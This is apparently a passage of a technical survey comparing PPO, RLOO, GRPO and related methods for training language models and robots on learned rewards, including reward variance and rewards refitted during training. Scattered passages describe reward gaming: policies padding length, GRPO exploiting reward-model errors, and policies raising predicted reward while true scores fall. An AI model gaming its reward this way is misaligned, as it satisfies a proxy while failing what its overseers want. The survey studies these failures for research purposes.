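Clipping also works differently on whole responses than on single tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes 65% more likely. A 20% limit on the whole response would already have stopped the update, while each token would still be far below a 20% limit.

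An engineer can also give the policy token-level rewards directly. Let $\varphi$ be an estimate of the final score from the text so far, equal to the actual score once the response is complete. If each token's reward is the change in $\varphi$, the rewards add up to the final score minus the estimate for the prompt alone. That estimate is the same for every response to the prompt, so the ranking of responses doesn't change.

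For example, the estimate $\varphi$ might start at 0.5, rise to 0.7 after a good opening, fall to 0.2 after a wrong figure and end at 0.3. The rewards are then +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, which add up to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Rewarding changes in the estimate is a case of potential-based shaping. If $\varphi$ is the score that the best policy would reach from each point, each reward is the token's optimal advantage.

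Using $\varphi$ itself as the reward at every token would be a mistake. A 500-token response whose estimate stays at 0.3 would receive a total reward of 150, while a 50-token response whose estimate stays at 0.9 would receive 45. The policy would learn to keep writing, for the same reason that it stayed on the stepping stone.

How to use a score for unfinished text therefore depends on what the score measures. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that judge incomplete reasoning only by the reward obtained so far. It argues that people imagine how the reasoning will probably continue and compare that continuation with the best alternative. If that is right, human scores of unfinished reasoning behave like $\varphi$, and an algorithm should use the change from one score to the next.

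Reliable numbers for single steps are hard to get. *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from compared clips, fits an advantage function but doesn't rely on its estimates for individual steps. It updates the policy on whole clips, weighted by their total advantage, to match how the function was fitted. Reward models for language have the same weakness when people have compared only complete responses. Those comparisons constrain the total score, but many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the comparisons equally well.

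## Which parts of PPO are needed for language models

PPO's critic is one way to divide a response's score among its tokens, but it requires training a second large network. Researchers developed the critic and PPO's other parts for games and robots, where training starts from a random policy and rewards can arrive throughout a long episode. A language model starts from a pretrained policy and usually gets one score per response, so some of the problems these parts solve may hardly arise.

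### How PPO came to language models

Ziegler and colleagues applied an existing PPO implementation to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They set the discount to 1 and made four passes over each batch without splitting it into minibatches. They used batches of 1,024 responses for style tasks and 512 for summarisation, and learning rates of about $10^{-5}$. They turned off dropout and left PPO's other settings at their defaults.

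Later projects at OpenAI changed PPO a little more. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave the critic its own network so that the critic's early updates couldn't damage the policy, and started that network as a copy of the reward model. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) made only one pass over each batch and mixed in training on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

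Hugging Face rebuilt the 2019 code and matched its learning curves on the style tasks. Some of the details that mattered are not part of PPO. The original code divides the model's outputs by the sampling temperature before it computes probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The code also sets the critic's output layer to zero at the start, so the critic first predicts a return of 0 everywhere. This suits the reward, which has already been normalised to an average of 0.

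The most surprising detail was in Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam divides each change by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. PyTorch shrinks that constant early in training, by a factor of about 32 on the first step at Adam's usual settings, and the older TensorFlow code does not. The same nominal settings therefore produced larger early updates in PyTorch. After two epochs of training, the policies compared as follows:

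| | Original TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio of new to old token probability | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Approximate KL divergence between the two policies | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam. With the largest model, PyTorch's version caused big spikes in the divergence from the reference policy, which reached 17.5 in one run. Copying published settings can evidently fail because of a constant that few people think of as a setting.

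Hugging Face failed to reproduce the summarisation results. Each run cost about $3,000, since it took almost four days on a machine priced at $31 an hour, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted instead of learning to copy relevant sentences as the original policy had.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

In a game, hundreds of later actions and chance make a single return a very noisy measure of one action. The critic reduces this noise, but errors in its predictions can bias the update. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) sets the balance with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

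$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Each $\delta$ is the change in the critic's prediction after one step, plus any reward from that step. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is a single $\delta$, which has little noise but depends entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual return minus the critic's prediction for the current state, so the critic is only a baseline and can't bias the update.

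When the only learned reward comes at the end, values of $\lambda$ below 1 reduce its direct effect on the advantages of early tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common choice, the final $\delta$, which contains the score, has a weight of $0.95^{T-1}$ in the first token's advantage for a response of $T$ tokens. This weight is 31% for the 24-token responses in the 2019 style tasks. For 500 tokens it is less than one part in 100 billion, so training on the opening of the response depends almost entirely on the critic's value estimates.

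In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B using PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The policy earned more reward at higher values of $\lambda$. They argue that noise is a smaller problem for language models because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step and the environment adds no randomness.

Dropping the critic also saves memory, because PPO usually keeps four large networks loaded (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic) and the simpler methods need only the first three.

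### Clipping and repeated passes

PPO's clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the policy is still identical to the one that produced it and every probability ratio is 1. Clipping can take effect once the policy has changed, on later updates that come from repeated passes over the batch or from minibatches within a single pass.

According to Lambert, language-model training commonly takes one to four gradient steps per batch, so the model has little time to drift from the version that generated the responses. In Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off either made no difference or slightly improved performance. Language-model training therefore doesn't need clipping when it takes a few small steps on fresh responses.

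Those conditions don't always hold. Some systems generate responses on one set of machines while another set updates the policy, so the responses may come from older parameters. The ratio then corrects for a real mismatch, but Lambert notes that token-level ratios can be numerically unstable, and a single large one can dominate an update. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) instead uses one ratio per response:

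$$\rho = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

For 500 tokens that each become 0.1% more likely, this ratio is only 1.001, so the length of a response no longer inflates it.

### The entropy bonus

A language model trained with a KL penalty already has an entropy bonus, as writing out the divergence shows:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}],$$

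where $H$ is the entropy. The first term pays for randomness, and the second pays for text that the reference policy finds likely. An ordinary entropy bonus has only the first term. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step and most of them would be nonsense, so paying for randomness alone rewards nonsense too. The two terms together reward variety among plausible continuations. A project that sets $\beta$ to zero loses both.

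### Baselines from a group of responses

REINFORCE needs no critic if something else can estimate the average score for a prompt. With $K$ responses to the prompt, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

Leaving out a response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

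$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}.$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 4, 2, 1 and 1. The scores for a second prompt have the same pattern, but the differences are a hundredth as large:

| First prompt: score | Leave-one-out | GRPO | Second prompt: score | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 2.02 | 0.027 | 1.63 |
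| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.82 | 1.99 | −0.013 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −1.33 | −0.82 | 1.99 | −0.013 | −0.82 |

The division accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two columns. Without it, GRPO's advantages would be the leave-one-out advantages multiplied by $(K-1)/K$, which is three quarters here. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, so it is equivalent to leave-one-out up to that constant.

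GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and adds the KL penalty to the loss token by token instead of subtracting it from the score. The original GRPO also averages the loss over each response's tokens. A bad response of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth as much correction per token as an equally bad one of 100 tokens, which makes it easier for the policy to produce long responses when it is wrong.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

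The second prompt's scores rank its responses exactly as the first prompt's do, but under leave-one-out they produce a gradient about a hundredth as large. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that this is a general problem. Let $V$ be the average reward for a prompt, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses, $L$ the response length, and $M$ a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the network's outputs. Then

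$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6LM\sigma^{2/3}.$$

A short argument shows why. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - V)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient's length is at most $\sigma$ times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$. Language models turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps this root-mean-square length below $\sqrt{2}LM$. So if $\sigma$ is tiny, the gradient is tiny, even when the average reward is very low. A much better response contributes almost nothing to $\sigma$ or to the gradient if the policy almost never produces it.

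The result also covers PPO, whose gradient equals this one at the start of each batch. Adam doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variance still contribute little compared with the others. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus weren't enough either. Supervised training on good responses before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

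*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\text{(variance)}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the initial policy's responses. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, because accuracy measures only whether the model ranks pairs of responses correctly, not how far apart it scores them.

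They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other responses, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They then rescaled all six to a common overall range and trained a policy on each with RLOO. The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly.

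After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, but this is weak evidence about accuracy in general because there were so few reward models, and one had its rewards deliberately compressed. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. During the first couple of passes, training on some learned rewards increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, which had a lower variance. With longer training, the true reward stopped improving sooner under the learned rewards, and it sometimes fell.

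Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single reward model suits every policy. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several language models, and the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise as much.

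### Should the standard deviation stay?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which gives prompts with little variance as much weight as the others and should counteract the slowdown. This is useful when small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as the true quality plus an error. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, then 96% of the variance is error. The division doesn't change that share, but it gives the prompt as much influence on the policy as one with reliable scores.

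*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly objects that GRPO's standardisation ignores how reliable each score is. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient for a prompt. For a given amount of error, this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, both with and without the division. Removing it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the responses, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another test, Arena-Hard, the rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. The policy's responses also became a little more varied.

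Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which keeps the relative sizes of the differences between prompts. Because GRPO standardises advantages within a group of $K$ responses, they can't exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 1.73 for four responses, so the paper's warning that they explode when a group's scores are nearly equal is overstated. But GRPO can still magnify small errors to that size on these prompts, where the scores carry the least information.

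### Comparisons with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with several simpler methods on two datasets, TL;DR for summaries and HH for helpful and harmless conversation. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against reference responses. The table gives the win rates in per cent. "Policy gradient with critic" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without the clipped ratio.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
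|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Replacing the critic with a plain moving average and treating the whole response as one action gains at most three points. Changing $\lambda$ and removing the ratio gains much more on Llama-7B, 20 points. Most of that gain is probably due to $\lambda$, since clipping was rarely active. Sampling several responses per prompt adds another 3.5 to 9.7 points, but requires generating two or four times as many responses.

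The PPO result on Llama-7B looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the algorithm. Its responses averaged 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and tuning the critic could well close much of the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study overoptimisation or check the win rates against human judgements.

Keeping the critic makes sense for some tasks. It assigns credit token by token, which leave-one-out and GRPO can't do. It also needs only one response per prompt, which helps when a response involves a long series of actions that is hard to repeat. Ahmadian and colleagues limit their conclusion to rewards for complete responses and leave open whether it applies to rewards for intermediate steps.

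More recent comparisons on learned rewards mostly leave PPO's critic out, so they show which simpler method works best rather than whether the critic is worth its cost. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons. On a test of difficult chat prompts, the results were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
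|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 2 | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

ReMax generates a second response by taking the most likely token at each step, and uses that response's score as its baseline. The scores are close, and a single response per prompt did as well as four. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its divergence from the reference policy. Hu and colleagues suspect that GRPO was exploiting errors in the reward model.

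Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

This expression is highest at $\rho = 1 + \varepsilon$ for a good response and $\rho = 1 - \varepsilon$ for a bad one. Clipping merely stops pushing once the ratio passes that point in the desired direction, while the penalty pulls it back, and it already slows the policy down inside the range. On Llama-3-8B with a learned reward and two responses per prompt, the penalty did better than RLOO with clipping on some measures:

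| | Before reinforcement learning | RLOO | With quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

Much of RLOO's apparent improvement came from longer responses, since its win rate dropped sharply after the correction for length. On general-ability tests, RLOO lost 12–16% and the penalty version lost 4–5%. These results are compatible with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping is unnecessary, because clipping rarely applies, while the penalty acts on every update after the first and can have a large effect. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from changing the policy more slowly, which a comparison with RLOO at a lower learning rate would have helped test.

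### Results with automatically checked answers

A program that checks a mathematical answer gives a reward of 0 or 1 with almost no error, so results from such tasks may not carry over to learned rewards. Li and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference on competition mathematics. But it made a large difference in *GDPO* (2026), where small Qwen models were trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for the correct call and the correct format. With the division, 76% of outputs had the correct format, and without it none did.

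Training can become unstable when it reuses each batch many times. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with rewards based on checked answers and 1 to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, despite its clipping. The quadratic penalty kept training stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

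Hu and colleagues included PPO with a critic in one experiment on checked answers, where a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematical problems with Python. PPO averaged 21.9% across the tests, GRPO 22.6%, and a version of REINFORCE++ that subtracts the group average 24.1%. In another experiment, they trained on only 30 competition problems. The GRPO model solved 95% of these, and the REINFORCE++ model solved 71%. On the next year's problems, the GRPO model solved none with a single attempt per problem and 0.4% with 16 attempts, while the REINFORCE++ model solved 2.5% and 40%.

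### Settings in recent training recipes

Most recent published recipes for learned rewards use groups of responses instead of a critic, and they allow much longer responses than recipes did in 2019. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes training with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* |
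|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO with critic | GRPO without the standard deviation | GRPO |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Batch size | 512 or 1,024 responses | 32 or 64 prompts | 512 |
| Longest response | 24 tokens on style tasks | 1,024 tokens | about 12,000 tokens |

The 2026 recipe uses a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and minibatches of 128, so it takes four gradient steps in each pass through a batch. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch in total. The recipe's clipping range is 0.0002, a thousandth of PPO's usual 0.2. If it applies that range to single tokens, clipping probably affects many of them after the first step, unlike in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as the field has moved towards checked answers, and that many reasoning projects turn them off.

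## A reward that changes during training

The comparisons of PPO, RLOO and GRPO on language models used a reward model that stayed fixed while the policy trained. But in the 2017 loop, every refit of the reward model changes the reward for behaviour the policy has already learned about.

### How a changing reward differs from a wrong or noisy one

Let $r_k(s,a)$ be the reward that the reward model gives action $a$ in state $s$ after the model's $k$-th refit. The reward is changing, or non-stationary, if $r_{k+1}(s,a)$ differs from $r_k(s,a)$. It is wrong if it differs from what people want, and noisy if the same action gets scores that scatter around a fixed average.

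Noise in the reward slows training but averages out over enough data. A reward that is wrong but fixed still gives the algorithm a consistent problem to solve, though the solution may be bad. When the reward changes, data from different times belongs to different problems, so more data doesn't help if most of it is old.

Refitting the reward model can make the reward more accurate and still disrupt training. Suppose the correct reward for a robot's knee bend is 0.7, and a refit raises the model's reward from 0.2 to 0.7. A critic that trains on equal numbers of records with the old and new rewards will learn 0.45.

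### What goes out of date

Three things can still reflect the old reward after a refit:

- **Stored rewards.** One batch from SAC's replay memory can mix the outputs of many reward models.
- **The critic's predictions.** A small change in every step's reward adds up to a large change in a state's value. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions for the next state, so old errors carry over into new targets.
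- **The policy.** A policy that has settled on the old reward rarely tries what the new one favours, which is why Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to TRPO.

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C and PPO avoid the first problem because they discard their data after a few updates. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) explains that Christiano and colleagues chose such methods because they cope better with changing rewards. But A2C and PPO still have a critic that can be out of date, and their policies can settle too early. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so only the policy can be out of date.

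Training on fresh data requires the policy to take many more steps in the environment. Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020) therefore chose an off-policy method with an entropy term in *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, even though they expected the reward to change.

### How PPO and DQN cope when the reward flips

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of method on a predefined reward rather than a learned one. An agent moves around a grid where green items earn +1 and red items −1. During training, the two values swap abruptly or gradually, every 100,000 or one million steps. Each run lasts two million steps.

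PPO adapted well to gradual swaps over a million steps and struggled most with abrupt swaps every 100,000 steps. DQN, which learns the value of each action from a replay memory, failed with every kind of swap. Both used the default settings of a standard software library. Steinparz and colleagues write in an appendix that these defaults gave "reasonable performance for both algorithms", but their main results support this only for PPO.

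DQN's default memory explains much of the failure. It holds a million steps and the rewards swap every 100,000 steps, so about half of the green items in a well-filled memory have a reward of +1 and half have −1. Their average reward is close to zero, so DQN can't learn from it which colour to collect. DQN's random exploration had also fallen to its minimum of 5% after the first tenth of training.

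DQN recovered from abrupt swaps when Steinparz and colleagues shrank the replay memory and restarted exploration at each swap. With a learned reward, the timing of each change is known because the training program refits the reward model itself. This avoids their objection that one rarely knows in advance when an environment will change.

An entropy bonus of 0.01 didn't help PPO after a reward swap. The policy could already collect items and only had to change which ones it collected. So the entropy bonus, the one setting that Christiano and colleagues changed, isn't needed every time a reward changes, though it may matter more when the newly rewarded behaviour is hard to find by chance.

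Even small changes in reward can do a lot of damage. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated agents with a replay memory of 5,000 episodes. A language model set the weights of an extra reward, only about 5% as large as the main one, and revised them during training. On a task where the agents spread out to cover landmarks, the results were:

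| Extra reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4% |
| Weights change at once | 15.2% |
| Weights follow a moving average | 86.7% |

The effect depended on the task. On a second task, where the agents almost never succeeded without help, any version of the extra reward was useful. These weights came from instructions rather than comparisons, but the stored rewards went out of date in the same way.

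### PEBBLE and relabelling

A program can't ask an environment what reward it would now give for a step taken an hour ago. It can ask a reward model. PEBBLE uses this to combine SAC with a reward that changes:

1. **Pretraining without a reward.** For 10,000 steps, the policy earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The bonus is the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored state. The first clips that people see then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching.
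2. **Comparing and refitting.** On the walking and running tasks, this happens every 20,000 steps. At the largest budget, the teacher compares 70 or 140 pairs each time, by default those for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%. An ensemble of three reward models then trains on all the comparisons so far.
3. **Relabelling.** The new reward model scores every step in the replay memory, and these scores overwrite the old ones.
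4. **Training the policy.** SAC collects new steps and trains on random samples from the whole memory until the next round of comparisons.

The table shows a memory with three steps, all from the same state in front of a door. The critic's target for an action is its reward plus 0.99 times the predicted value of the next state. The example leaves out SAC's entropy term and sets that predicted value to 1 for all three steps.

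| Action | Source of the stored reward | Stored reward | New reward | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step back | Pretraining bonus | 1.5 | −0.1 | 2.49 | 0.89 |
| Push | First reward model | 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.59 | 0.69 |
| Pull | Second reward model | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.69 |

Before relabelling, stepping back looks best because it was once unfamiliar, and pulling looks worst, but afterwards pulling looks best. Relabelling needs no new comparisons or environment steps, and it makes the pretraining data useful for the real task.

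But relabelling didn't correct the critic. If the state behind the open door is worth 3 under the new reward, the target for pulling should be 3.67 instead of 1.69. SAC reaches 3.67 only after further training on the relabelled steps corrects the critic's prediction for the next state.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots that had to walk or run. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher, it performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Their PPO version of the 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched SAC trained on the true reward on six robot arm tasks, though it was allowed 25,000 or 50,000 comparisons on the hardest of them.

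They also removed parts of the method on the four-legged walking task, with ten runs per version. Relabelling greatly improved performance, and pretraining improved it further. The Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons of clips, whereas the 2017 experiment had used 900. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and presumably knew what kind of answers would help.

### PPO against SAC with imperfect teachers

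PEBBLE's advantage over the PPO version could have come from its pretraining or its choice of queries. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same pretraining and the same rule for choosing queries. They tested the methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks (pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole), with ten runs per condition.

There were six simulated teachers. One always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The others each differed from it in one way:

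- choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities
- giving the wrong answer 10% of the time
- skipping pairs in which both clips were poor
- calling similar clips equal
- giving more weight to the end of a clip

The SAC-based method did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. Reusing old data therefore works well once the stored rewards are updated. Both methods often did badly with the teacher that made mistakes and the one that chose at random, so wrong answers were often a bigger problem than the choice of algorithm.

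Neither study shows that default settings are good enough for every task. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee, Smith and Abbeel say they didn't alter "any hyperparameters of the original SAC algorithm", but their learning rate ranged from 0.0001 on the four-legged robot to 0.001 on the running one. This suggests that SAC needed a suitable learning rate for each task but no special settings for a learned reward.

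*B-Pref* tuned hyperparameters separately for each environment. SAC's learning rates matched those in the PEBBLE experiments on the tasks that both covered, while PPO's clipping range was twice as large. SAC's settings may carry over better, but the same group ran both studies and could have started its search from the earlier values.

### Reusing old data in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) solved the problem of stored rewards three years before PEBBLE, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained a version of DQN whose replay memory contains no rewards. The current reward model scores each batch when the algorithm draws it. With 32 stored steps per batch and a batch every four steps of play, the reward model computes 800,000 scores for every 100,000 steps of play. Relabelling the full memory once in that time would have taken about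 a million, so the two approaches require about the same amount of computation.

They compared their scores with those of the 2017 policy-gradient runs. These are results without demonstrations from human players, which they used in their other experiments:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
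| Breakout | 100 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |

Neither method is better overall. On Qbert, which one scores higher depends on the number of labels. DQN also did better there with half as many labels, so small differences in this table mean little.

Another of their experiments is more informative about whether a changing reward is harmful. They took the final reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. If the changes did much damage, a fixed and fully trained reward model should have worked better, but it didn't work significantly better on any of the nine games.

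### How often to refit, and what to keep

Researchers still use relabelling. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, for example, describes a 2026 traffic-control system that trains DQN on a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences. The system relabels the whole replay memory each time it refits the reward model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no reward model to refit, so it offers no default for the refit interval. The *B-Pref* experiments with SAC used an interval of 5,000 steps on the robot-arm tasks and 20,000 or 30,000 on the walking tasks. Ibarz and colleagues refitted every 100,000 steps, but when they used human labellers, new labels arrived only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Frequent refits give the policy less time to exploit an error in the reward model, but also give the critic less time to adjust.

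Normalising the reward makes the critic easier to train. Without normalisation, if a refit doubles the scale of the reward, the critic has to double all its predictions even though the best policy hasn't changed. Reinitialising the critic would remove its old predictions, but would also discard whatever was still correct.

Work on changing environments suggests that discarding everything an algorithm has learned is wasteful. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started from an algorithm that forgets all it has learned at scheduled times. They let it keep part of its knowledge, or restart only when its policy no longer suited the environment. These changes reduced the reward it lost, compared with following the best policy at each moment, by up to 91%. The same approach seems promising for refitted reward models,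 since a new one often scores most behaviour much as the previous one did, but these experiments didn't test it on rewards learned from comparisons.

Another approach keeps the old data but samples it more selectively. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports an 11.54% improvement over other ways of sampling from a replay memory, on four simulated robot tasks whose rewards or physics changed. Relabelling is simpler if only a learned reward has changed, but it can't correct stored steps if the physics has changed.

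For language models, the main question is whether to keep the policy when the reward model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of updating the reward model with human feedback and then training the policy on it again. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains. Starting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from an earlier round's result often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even when trained on a better reward model.

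### Can a new policy learn from the final reward model?

A team might want to reuse a finished reward model with a larger network or a better algorithm. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works. In their terms, the sampler is the policy that trains alongside the reward model, and a relearner is a new policy that trains on the frozen model.

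The experimenters used SAC with relabelling on the HalfCheetah robot. A simulated teacher made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the sampler trained in total, from one million to eight million steps, which also changed the time between rounds from 20,000 to 160,000 steps. For each setting, they ran the whole procedure ten times and trained five relearners on each final reward model.

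Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. With eight million steps, the sampler soon performed well, so most of the comparisons were between two good clips. With one million, the comparisons covered bad, mediocre and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer runs could judge good running but gave poor guidance to a policy that could not yet run. The sampler no longer needed that guidance, but every relearner needs it at the start of training.

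If this explanation is right, discarding old comparisons should make the reward model even harder to reuse. The 2017 Atari experiments kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons. The effect may not be universal, because McKinney and colleagues didn't find it on a small grid and HalfCheetah's true reward is unusually simple.

The design of the reward model mattered a lot in a different grid, which had two rooms and gave the policy reward for staying in one of them. The sampler seldom visited the other room, so the comparisons gave little information about it, and a single reward model sometimes gave places there a very high reward by accident. With a single model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many earned nearly no reward. Averaging five reward models lowered the accidental peaks, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed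 about the same either way, so their results did not reveal the problem.

Similar failures had occurred in the Atari experiments with frozen reward models. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than those trained while the reward model was changing. The new policies raised the predicted reward while the game score fell. During online training, new comparisons can correct such errors in the reward model soon after the policy begins to exploit them.

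McKinney and colleagues argue that if the only policy that performs well is the sampler, which was trained alongside the reward model, the method has learned a policy and not really a reward. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the policy, since they can discard the reward model. But the sampler's success is poor evidence that the reward model is correct, so anyone who plans to reuse the model should first test it by training new policies on it.

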